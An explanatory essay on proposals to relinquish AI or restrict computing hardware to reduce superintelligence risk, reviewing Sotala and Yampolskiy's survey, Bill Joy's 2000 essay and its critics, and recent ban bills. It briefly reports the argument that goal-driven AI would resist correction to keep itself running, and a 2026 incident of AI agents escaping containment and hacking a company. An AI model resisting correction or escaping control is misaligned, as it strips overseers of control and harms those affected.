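# Relinquishing AI and restricting computing hardware as responses to the risk from superintelligence

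## What relinquishment and hardware restriction mean

Relinquishment means deliberately giving up a technology because people judge it too dangerous to have. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the word usually refers to the proposal that nobody should build machines whose general intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans, whatever good such machines might do. Supporters of hardware restriction would limit the manufacture, power, ownership or use of computer chips, so that dangerous AI lacks the computing power it needs. Both proposals respond to the fear that a machine much more capable than people might slip out of their control and do irreversible harm. A research ban has to stop people from working certain things out wherever anyone owns a computer, while a limit on chips applies to factory-made objects that inspectors can count.

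### The terms

Researchers call a chess program that can only play chess a narrow AI system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, could do most intellectual work that people can do. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field in *Physica Scripta*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) require AGI to perform at human level or better in a wide variety of domains, including domains new to it. They distinguish sharply between narrow AI and AGI for simplicity, but acknowledge that the real difference may be less clear.

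Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of a machine that could outdo any man, "however clever", at intellectual activities, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later specified that these include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Most writers define the term with about this much precision, as Sotala and Yampolskiy remark. In practice, its use also overlaps with that of AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill in the United States Congress, counts a system that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks as superintelligence, though most people in the field would call it AGI.

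A present-day AI system needs algorithms, data and chips. The algorithms are the programs by which a machine learns from examples and then produces answers. The data are the examples, such as text, images, computer code and records of games. During training, the chips run the algorithms on the data and adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model does its task well. After that, anyone who has the weights can run the model, usually on far fewer chips than training took. Algorithms, data and weights are information, so people can copy them and send them abroad, and nobody can reliably recall the copies, whereas copying an advanced chip takes a factory. Much of the argument about whether relinquishment could work depends on this difference.

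Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, or the capacity for that calculation. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Engineers measure training compute in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The two are easy to mix up, partly because many authors write FLOP per second as "FLOPS".

The House version of the superintelligence bill generally defines an AI system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This is a compute threshold, a total amount of compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer in the world could do about 10¹⁶ operations per second, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. At that speed, the machine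 would have had to run nonstop for 10⁹ seconds, or nearly 32 years, to reach the bill's threshold.

More compute has generally produced more capable systems, but better algorithms can reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic efficiency. Hardware can also get ahead of algorithms, leaving a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than current AI uses. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite two estimates of the human brain's capacity, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a 2012 supercomputer already fell between them. (The comparison is loose, since there is no reliable way to convert brain operations into FLOP.) If hardware stays ahead, whoever finds the right program for AGI could run thousands or millions of copies at once. So a ban that stopped research while chips kept improving might make the eventual jump in capability larger, which is one reason to consider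 restricting chips as well as research.

### Why some people expect a catastrophe

An AI system could be dangerous without being malevolent, because it pursues whatever goals its programming or training gave it. These may differ from what its makers intended, since nobody knows how to write human values down completely. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and keep itself running, so a system with the wrong goal could be expected to resist correction. If it were also far more capable than the people trying to stop it, they might fail. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a risk catastrophic if it could kill ten million people or more, and existential if it threatens human extinction. Many of the writers they survey put AGI in that range, while others think superintelligence is impossible or too remote to worry about.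 They add that any proposed remedy has to ensure that nearly all AGIs are safe, or that something keeps the unsafe ones from doing serious damage.

### Relinquishment among the other responses

Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, first released their survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, as a technical report in 2013. In a blog post of the same title, Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of the field and said it had 82 pages and over 250 references. It is still useful for comparing relinquishment with the alternatives proposed at the time. The survey sorts the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on an AGI (such as confining it to an isolated computer), and designs that would make an AGI itself safe. Relinquishment is one of five actions by society.

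| Response | What its supporters propose | Sotala and Yampolskiy's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | AGI is remote, or harmless, or too far off for useful work; a few writers would not mind if machines replaced humanity | Requires a confident belief in at least one of these claims, which they do not think justified |
| Integrate AI into society | Laws, property rights and taxes that let humans and AGIs live together; fostering good values | Works only if someone can already build safe AGIs, so safe design should come first |
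| Regulate research | Review boards, an international treaty, public money for safety research, surveillance | Very difficult, but they generally support it, because an arms race would be among the worst outcomes |
| Enhance humans | Links between brains and computers; copying human minds into computers | Copying minds is the most promising version and might help, with several problems of its own |
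| Relinquish technology | Outlaw AGI; restrict hardware | Not viable |

The last row has two branches. One is outlawing AGI, for which the survey cites Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues. They feared that AGI would force society to abandon human-centred values, and considered banning it permanently or until that conflict could be resolved. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, who wrote mainly about genetic engineering, also thought that AGI research should stop. The sociologist James Hughes objected that a ban would only move the work to other countries, and that no clear line divides safe AGI research from dangerous research.

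The writers in the hardware branch are Anthony Berglas, who wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, and the essayist Gwern Branwen, who pointed out that few factories make advanced chips. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is somewhat apart from both branches. He rejected broad relinquishment, which means giving up a whole field, but accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which forbids particular dangerous uses or designs while the field continues. According to the survey, most writers reject broad relinquishment.

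The line between regulation and relinquishment is less clear than the table suggests. The survey classes Grant Wilson's proposed treaty as regulation. The treaty would oblige states to regulate dangerous research, or even prohibit it for a time, once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". The survey also classes as regulation Yampolskiy's own proposal for review boards that could ban some AGI research completely. Weng's ban, which might also be temporary, counts as relinquishment. A temporary halt could therefore go in either row, so the survey's verdict on relinquishment doesn't cover every kind of halt.

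"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" concludes that relinquishment is not "a viable class of proposals". It argues that relinquishment has many of the same problems as regulation, "but to a greater extent". According to the paper, attempts to distinguish AGI from narrow AI have failed, and a single country that refuses to cooperate could bring about the catastrophe. Limits in one country may even encourage others to hurry, since the first to develop AGI could gain an immense economic and military advantage. The paper adds that nobody has ever given up a general, multi-use technology similar to AGI for good, and it finds no theoretical reason to believe that relinquishment would work in the future.

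The first reason is about permanence, so it counts more against giving up AGI forever than against delaying it for ten or twenty years while people work on making it safe. The second is that a theoretical reason is lacking. Yet just before this, the survey reports Branwen's argument that advanced chips depend on a small number of expensive, centralised factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. That looks like at least the beginning of a theoretical reason, and the survey does not answer it. The verdict treats relinquishment and hardware restriction together, but the survey's only evidence against hardware restriction in particular is a footnote saying that Berglas changed his mind and thinks it impossible to restrict hardware effectively or to prevent AGI by any other means.

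The survey also reflects the time when it was written. It reports the view that AGI would need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons do and would be easier to hide, although it notes that advanced research tends to need large investments, which somebody might detect. A legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead assumes that the most worrying systems need so much compute that they can be identified by it. If that is right, secrecy is a somewhat weaker objection to relinquishment, but the objection would regain its strength if algorithmic efficiency rose fast enough.

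### From Butler to the ban bills

The idea is much older than the computer. In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later became known as a novelist. In the letter, which is reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler applied Darwin's theory, then only a few years old, to machinery. He argued that people were building their own successors by making machines ever more powerful and better able to regulate themselves.

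Butler expected the machines to treat people rather kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines would depend on humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He still called for "war to the death", with every machine destroyed without exception. If this was impossible, he argued, then the mischief was already done and humanity's servitude had begun.

It is hard to tell how serious he was. Two years later, in the same paper, he called it a mistake to think of machines as living rivals and described them as extra limbs of the human body. But critics of the idea have kept raising the objection he had tried to turn to his advantage, that people cannot in practice give the technology up.

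The modern argument dates from April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, suggested in *Wired* that people might have to give up parts of AI research, along with parts of genetics and nanotechnology. Berglas targeted processors instead in 2008, and Branwen targeted chip factories in 2012. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked developers for a pause, meaning a temporary halt. The institute went further in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the institute's new statement asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be "done safely and controllably". Such a conditional prohibition has no end date and lifts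 only when its conditions are met.

In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, a model its president thought might already qualify as AGI. On the same day Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In late November OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. On the same day Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. But he still called stopping or pausing AI development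 "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

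## Bill Joy's argument for relinquishment

Amodei's complaint that stopping AI is both infeasible and undesirable is close to what some critics told Bill Joy in 2000. Joy was an unlikely person to ask for a halt, because he had co-founded Sun Microsystems, written much of the Berkeley version of Unix and helped design three families of microprocessor. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his worry to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where Ray Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such machines as science fiction, and was disturbed that an inventor with Kurzweil's record expected them soon.

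### The premises and the conclusion

The essay is long and personal, and Joy never lays out his argument in steps. Reduced to its premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) can all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a self-copying organism or machine could spread from a single accident or misuse.
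2. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information. The new technologies require mainly knowledge, so small groups and even individuals will be able to use them.
3. Companies are developing these technologies for profit and in competition, whereas governments developed the great weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories.
4. Defensive shields and escape into space would either fail or be about as dangerous as the threat.

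Joy concludes that the only realistic course is relinquishment, which he defines as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy argues by elimination, so his conclusion depends on how complete his list of alternatives is. The list is short, and he says little about designing intelligent machines to be safe or about banning particular uses while allowing a field to continue. Kurzweil (2000) replied with a position similar to the second, arguing that the technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

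Joy also doesn't say which knowledge people should stop pursuing. He writes that humanity might understand what to relinquish if it could first agree on what it wanted. The essay supports Salon's (2000) reading that he wanted a slower technological race and tighter control of the three fields, but it also supports the stronger reading that he wanted people to give up at least one of them.

### Intelligent machines

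Joy treats AI as part of robotics, and he describes three rather different ways in which it could go wrong.

One of Joy's concerns is dependence on machines. He quotes a long passage he found in a book by Kurzweil, about people who let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Without anyone seizing power, the decisions that keep society running eventually become too complex for humans, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, wrote the passage. Joy called him criminally insane but saw some merit in this part of his reasoning. He later told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he wished online readers could tell more easily which words were his own and which were Kaczynski's.

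Joy also warns of economic competition from robots, an argument he takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec compared humans with the marsupials of South America. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals from the north wiped out nearly all of them within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, Moravec argued, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought taxes on the robots' output might support humans in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

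Joy himself adds the prospect of a robot species. He writes that once an intelligent robot exists, it is only "a small step" to one that can make evolved copies of itself. Of the three arguments, only this one depends on self-replication, so showing that robots will never reproduce would not answer Kaczynski or Moravec.

Joy thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and he based the date on hardware. He had expected progress in chips to run into physical limits around 2010. Then he learned of advances in molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, and changed his mind. By 2030, he wrote, engineers would probably be able to build machines in quantity that were a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. (In a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, Joy had given the date as 2029.)

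A million is about twenty doublings, so the forecast implies one doubling every eighteen months for thirty years. In March 2000 Intel released a one-gigahertz Pentium III, one of the fastest processors then available for a personal computer, which could do at most about 4 × 10⁹ operations per second. In October 2022 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for personal computers, which can do about 8 × 10¹³. That is a 20,000-fold gain in twenty-two and a half years. Joy's rate would have given fifteen doublings, or about 33,000-fold, so his forecast was a little high. The comparison favors his forecast because a graphics card reaches that speed only on work that splits into thousands of parallel pieces, but training an AI system is such work.

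The gain Joy predicted came from silicon, however, not from molecular electronics as he had expected. By 2003 he was less confident. He told Reiss that Moore's law, the exponential improvement of silicon chips, might end around 2014. If chips had improved at his original rate until then and stopped, the gain would have been only about 650-fold.

Joy gives much less argument for the step from fast hardware to intelligence. He says that a million-fold gain would be enough to realise Kurzweil's and Moravec's dreams, but doesn't explain how anyone would write the software. His own experience gave him reason to doubt that faster hardware would be enough. He admits in the essay that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and he complained to Reiss that personal computers had become 25 times faster than an old supercomputer while software was nowhere near 25 times better. Even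 so, 2030 no longer looks like a rash date for machine intelligence, given that OpenAI's president thought in 2026 that Astra might already qualify as AGI. There is less sign of the robot species, since nobody has built a robot that can make copies of itself from raw materials.

### The extinction estimates

Joy quotes two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy points out that neither estimate includes disasters short of extinction.

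Very little supports either number. Joy gives no calculation or time period for them, and he doesn't say how much of the risk comes from robots rather than from plagues or nuclear war. In a footnote he adds that Leslie thinks extinction is substantially more probable if one accepts the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. Carter argues that we should be reluctant to believe that we are exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever live.

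Suppose, for illustration, that humanity will either die out after 200 billion people have lived or survive until 200 trillion have. A person picked at random from the longer history has a one in a thousand chance of being among the first 200 billion, while everyone in the shorter history is among them. On Carter's reasoning, if we find ourselves among the first 200 billion, we should multiply the odds of early extinction by a thousand. Someone who began with a probability of 1 percent would end up at about 91 percent, but someone who began with 0.001 percent would end up at only about 1 percent. The result therefore depends on a starting estimate that the argument does not supply. Leslie makes this point in the passage that Joy quotes, and Joy had called the argument controversial in his 1999 talk.

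The essay includes only one calculated probability of catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. Leslie's 30 percent is not based on any comparable calculation. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, was less pessimistic about the same technologies and thought that humanity would most likely muddle through "with only a few major catastrophes".

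Joy might answer that he doesn't need to estimate the probability of extinction. He suggests that people should proceed with great caution if it is even possible. That possibility is a reason for caution, but it isn't enough to justify giving up technologies that he says offer "untold promise".

### Self-replication and small groups

Sid Karin, director of a national partnership for supercomputing in the United States, asked in July 2000 why Joy had named only these three technologies. Karin wrote that computers already raised hard moral questions. He gave the example of identity chips, which vets were implanting in pets and which might be used on children and eventually to locate everyone all the time. This example does little to weaken Joy's argument, because Joy chose the three technologies for their potential to self-replicate, and a tracking chip can't copy itself.

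Karin's argument about benefits is stronger. He wanted scientists to describe the promise of new technologies as well as the danger, and he wondered whether unwillingness to do so was keeping people from making the best use of nuclear power. Joy mentions cures for most diseases and longer lives, but he never weighs them against the risk. Max More's harsher *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic.

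The most detailed reply on self-replication came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, argue that organisms and machines can replicate only in surroundings that supply what they lack, and that people can change those surroundings. Their example is an Australasian seaweed that was spreading along the sea floor off France and California. It had no predators there, and the seaweeds it displaced could not organise against it. Humans, by contrast, have organised against disease with sanitary codes, the reporting of infections and even norms against spitting. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently also destroys its means of spreading. Brown and Duguid expect early artificial replicators to be weak and easy to contain, and they quote a paper by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, who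 wrote that such replicators work in carefully controlled environments.

This is a good reply to the fear of mindless replicators. It works less well against intelligent ones, which could notice what people were doing to their surroundings and respond. Brown and Duguid answer that case mainly by denying that it will arise soon. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language or common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a robotics conference in 2000 at which experts were asked to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans, and collectively answered zero. Much of their reassurance about AI depended on this part of the reply, which is less convincing now that AI systems learn from enormous numbers of examples and can hold a conversation.

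Brown and Duguid's point about surroundings still matters for AI, though in a way that neither they nor Joy discussed. Joy thought of replication on computer networks as a nuisance that could at worst bring down a network. But an AI system is software, and copying its weights is far easier than building a second robot. The copies need computers to run. If Brown and Duguid are right that people can control a replicator through its environment, then for AI the environment to control is the supply of chips.

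The need for chips also complicates Joy's claim that knowledge alone will be enough for small groups. At full speed, one RTX 4090 would need almost 4,000 years to reach the House superintelligence bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A small group could know exactly how to train a system at that threshold and still be unable to do it. Joy's claim fits much better when a small group has obtained the weights of a system that someone else trained. It would also become more accurate if algorithms became efficient enough for small groups to afford the training.

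The materials for nuclear weapons were also never quite as secure as Joy's contrast suggests. Brown and Duguid mention in a footnote that a nuclear plant in Scotland had recently failed to account for nearly 375 pounds of uranium.

### Companies, markets and institutions

Joy believed that commercial development would make the new technologies harder to control. Governments could confine weapons research to places like Los Alamos, but a profitable technology has many developers, and none of them makes money by publicising the dangers. Later in 2000, he told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that he was less afraid of a madman than of "some sort of normal business venture" with a disastrous, unforeseen outcome.

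His critics thought he had left out the role of society. In their first reply, in mid-April 2000, Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the later ones trivial. Their main example was nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat and light every home, and as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country had only about 100. Protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties had all got in the way, as had costs and technical problems that the forecasters had assumed would not matter.

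Kurzweil defended long extrapolations. In Partisan Review (2002), he described a meeting at Harvard where a Nobel Prize-winning biologist said that runaway nanotechnology was a hundred years off. Kurzweil answered that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every ten years. On that assumption, a century's worth of progress would take about thirty years. His answer depends on the doubling continuing, and Brown and Duguid objected that such extrapolations leave out everything that might change the trend.

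They also had an example of commercial pressure slowing a technology. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years consumers were boycotting it, Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, and a modified corn called StarLink had contaminated other crops. Aventis, the company that licensed StarLink, had earned less than $1 million from the licences and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination. A company can be easier to stop than a secret weapons laboratory because it depends on customers.

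It's a fair point, but it covers only harms that people survive and can trace to a company. No court could collect damages for the end of the biosphere. In a paper on nanotechnology that Joy cites, David Forrest makes the argument more precisely. If the law held developers strictly liable for whatever they destroyed, none could cover the risk, so in theory nobody should develop nanotechnology. When Reiss asked why investors kept funding the three fields, Joy said they don't have to pay the bill.

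The history of nuclear power can also be read in Joy's favour, because people who thought the technology dangerous set out to limit it and helped to hold it back. Brown and Duguid came close to accepting this. They compared Joy with Malthus, who expected population to outrun food, and suggested that such warnings can prevent the disasters they predict by prompting people to act. They hoped that society would prove Joy wrong, and thought this made it "all the more right" to raise the alarm. They also called for radically new institutions. Joy similarly told Walker that society lacked the mechanisms to make such decisions and would have to develop them. But he was more pessimistic about the time available, because he thought technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture.

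### Shields

The idea of defending against self-replicating machines is older than Joy's essay. Writers had worried about such machines since the 1910s, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits the nanotechnologist K. Eric Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular ones. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a danger known in the field as the gray goo problem. He added that such replicators could be impossible to stop, at least "if we make no preparation", so he proposed building a shield of defensive nanomachines in advance. These would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system deals with germs.

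The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later book that Drexler co-wrote, outlines a scheme that separates experimental devices from approved products. Once a device had passed inspection, special-purpose machines could make it cheaply and in large numbers. People could then have what they wanted without breaking the safety rules, which would leave fewer dangerous replicators for a defensive shield to stop.

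Joy had two objections. A shield strong enough to protect the biosphere might malfunction and attack it, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, and he thought nothing could prevent this. He also argued that attackers have a basic advantage because defence has to be perfect. He told Walker that to be safe from viruses, a defender has to stop every one, including those nobody has seen before. He thought shields against robots would face similar difficulties, but he gave no separate argument about them.

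The objections are serious, and even a sceptic of relinquishment could share them. A novelist who had written about nanotechnology said in Nanotechnology Now (2004) that Drexler's shields seemed suicidal, but admitted he had been troubled to find no workable alternative. But Joy's demand for a perfect defence depends on his belief that one escaped replicator can destroy everything. If Brown and Duguid are right that early replicators would be fragile, a defence could occasionally fail without catastrophe.

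The same demand is also a problem for Joy's own proposal. If one failure is enough to end the world, relinquishment has to be perfect too, because a single laboratory that carried on could cause that failure, and people who had relinquished the technology might have nothing to defend themselves with. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, Kurzweil thought that researchers were moving away from self-replicating machines largely for political reasons, and that the world would still need them to defend against malevolent ones. Joy shows that shields are dangerous, but does not compare their danger with that of an incomplete ban.

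Joy may have softened his position somewhat by 2003, when he told Reiss that since the technologies would not stop themselves, people had to do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start". The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* welcomed the remark. Giving responsible developers a head start fits the position of Drexler, who had founded the institute, better than it fits a ban on research.

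### What Joy asked for and how he answered his critics

Joy devotes only a small part of the essay to practical proposals. He wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering activity on computer networks as well as physical sites. He conceded that this would be difficult and would take away some of people's privacy and freedom of action. He wanted companies to be transparent enough for others to tell forbidden work from permitted work, presumably in return for new protections for their intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, and report violations even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as evidence that relinquishment was possible.

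Brown and Duguid thought these remedies looked weak beside the threat, and described them mainly as principled individuals refusing to take part. This is not quite fair to Joy, who had also asked for inspections. Their worry about overreaction is more persuasive. Malthus expected the population to be 256 times larger by 2000. It grew only about sixfold, but his forecast helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. They argued that a society that overestimates the danger from technology may come to treat civil liberties as a luxury. Joy thought the technology itself endangered liberty, and told Reiss that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties.

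Joy mostly repeated his warning in later years and did not revise the argument. In autumn 2001 he published another essay, "Forfeiting the Future", which Resurgence's *Author Profile* summarizes as a warning that powerful new technologies threaten life on Earth. Two years later he told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written in 2000 and that very few of the criticisms had been well considered. He said the most interesting ones concerned what people should do. He had published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon after the 2000 essay and wished it had received more attention. He had also written a book of prescriptions but was holding it back because they did not satisfy him.

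By then his position on enforcement, or at least its emphasis, had changed. He said he was not asking the government to control technology, because centralised strategies don't work. He wanted scientific communities to police themselves, with international organisations promoting ethical conduct. When asked what would make scientists accept this, he answered, "Catastrophe." This position is hard to reconcile with his original argument that one accident or one small group could be enough to cause a catastrophe, because voluntary restraint does not stop people who decline to practise it.

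Joy also recognizes that knowledge is inherently hard to limit. To make a nuclear bomb, people have to mine uranium and then put it through a long industrial process to enrich it or turn some of it into plutonium in a reactor. Ideas, he writes, "don't need to be mined and refined", and people can copy them freely, so they can't be taken back once they are released. He offers this as a reason to act early, but that means forbidding research before anyone knows what it will find, and Joy never explains how to tell in advance which research to forbid.

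## Saying what is forbidden

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone could judge in advance which research to forbid. In a reply to Joy in MIT Technology Review, he wrote that developments that look frightening today may turn out to be mirages. Later writers disagreed about how precisely a ban could separate forbidden from permitted work, and about whether AI work can be divided this way at all.

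### Broad and fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's account of the dangers and said that he often ended up defending it against sceptics, but he objected to the scale of the remedy. Kaczynski wanted to give up all modern technology, and Joy was willing to give up whole fields, which is broad relinquishment. Kurzweil thought neither could work. He argued that miniaturisation leads to nanotechnology and that a great many groups are pursuing it for different reasons, so a government could not cancel it like a single project. He also argued that a ban on the field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, including terrorists. In the version of his reply in Communications of the ACM, he introduced this as his most important objection.

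Kurzweil did accept fine-grained relinquishment. His main example was the Foresight Institute's guideline that nanotechnologists should not build machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He also mentioned a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for copying themselves. In a design that Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture, a replicator would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server. If the server's operators stopped sending them, an escaped machine could continue to exist but could not multiply. Living cells carry their own DNA, so Kurzweil thought nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect.

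These prohibitions are well chosen because an engineer can tell from a design whether a machine carries its own copying instructions, and because that feature is the source of the uncontrolled spread Joy feared. The field also loses little, since a nanotechnology factory can be useful without being able to reproduce in the wild.

Kurzweil quoted, with partial approval, Kaczynski's claim that modern technology is a unified system, so nobody can remove its bad parts and keep the good ones. This is awkward for Kurzweil's own argument, because if the claim were true at every scale, fine-grained relinquishment would be impossible too. Presumably he thought it was true of whole fields but not of particular designs.

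In 2005 Kurzweil and Joy agreed on a specific restriction. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) recounts that they wrote a joint statement in the *New York Times* condemning the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and asking for international agreements to limit such publications. Even Max More's harsh *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* allowed that fine-grained relinquishment could at least reduce the dangers.

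Sotala and Yampolskiy report that in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) Kurzweil again supported partial relinquishment of dangerous technologies, but thought it might be insufficient for AGI. He expected machine intelligence to become tightly integrated with society, and he doubted that anyone could yet devise a strategy that would guarantee its safety. He thought the best course for now was to foster good values in society and hope that AGIs would reflect them. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that some AGIs might never adopt benevolent values, whatever their environment.

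The nanotechnology rules are hard to apply to AI. Self-copying is a special and rather difficult ability for a physical machine, but anyone can copy a program. A developer could make a model require permission from a central server each time it runs, but anyone who obtained the weights could delete the check, though a check inside the chip would be harder to remove. The main danger would come from an AI system's ability to plan well, write software and persuade people, rather than from copying. Those abilities also make the system useful, so there is no small, separate feature to give up.

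### Bans and review boards

Other writers proposed giving up AGI as a whole. In *Enough* (2003), McKibben supported his call to stop AGI research with examples of technologies that societies had abandoned. Weng and colleagues proposed a ban, possibly temporary, to avoid a conflict of values in which, as Sotala and Yampolskiy put it, society would have to adopt "robot–human dual values".

This reason applies even to AGI that stays under human control, because an obedient machine might also cause the conflict, for instance if people came to believe that it had rights. The ban would therefore cover both safe and unsafe AGI. Officials wouldn't have to tell the two apart, but they would still have to tell AGI from other software. Whoever lifted the ban would also have to judge that society had settled a dispute about values, which is a vaguer condition than most safety tests.

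The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner proposed a milder measure, a federal board that would review research projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. He thought dedicated work on the AGI problem could wait while people gathered information. Besides its body of experts, Wilson's treaty would provide for ethical oversight organisations for researchers, monitoring for abuse, and some oversight of scientific publications. Yampolskiy modelled his boards on the review boards of medical and social science. Short of banning AGI research, they could supervise it or limit its funding.

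A board has an advantage over a statute because its members can consider what might go wrong with a particular design, without needing a definition of AGI that fits every future system. But somebody still has to decide which projects the board reviews. Posner's law would apply to dangerous areas and Yampolskiy's boards to research related to AGI, so a developer who calls a project a search engine or a programming tool might never submit it. If the rule is too broad, the board has to read the plans of every company that uses machine learning. Medical boards mostly avoid this problem because they review studies that use human subjects, and human subjects are easy to recognise.

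### Is there a line to draw?

In 2001, Hughes objected that there is no line between safe and dangerous AGI research. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he also thought biological weapons were a bad precedent for giving up AGI, because no country had renounced peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, and doing so would not be desirable. In his 2007 essay, Hughes extended the point to nuclear and chemical technology, arguing that complete prohibition of any of the three had never been politically feasible because they also had beneficial uses. He wanted a strong global regulator instead.

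Hughes's alternative also requires a boundary between the systems it targets and other systems. He proposed that the groups who fight computer viruses should also watch for "self-willed information architectures", which they would have to be able to recognize. A regulator still needs a boundary, but it can be less precise than the one a prosecutor needs, because a regulator who is unsure about a system can attach a condition to it instead of shutting it down.

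Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, give the fullest version of the objection. They were developing an open-source AGI themselves, so a ban would have stopped their own work. They believed there was a clear conceptual difference between narrow AI and AGI, but they could not turn it into a rigorous test for separating narrow systems from "proto-AGI", meaning systems that represent dramatic partial progress towards AGI. They asked at what level of intelligence a government should ban a conversational search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot.

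They found it hard to imagine the American government making people give up Google for the AltaVista of 1997 on the grounds that better language processing is a step towards AGI. They also asked how officials would stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical formula with a more effective learning program. A dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop largely to devise tests for AGI, but they reached no definite conclusions and recommended a looser kind of evaluation.

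Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, would welcome an indefinite delay of AGI until someone could guarantee that such machines were safe. Without effective regulation, though, he thinks AGI will probably arrive through a gradual, messy series of improvements that blur the distinction between it and narrow AI.

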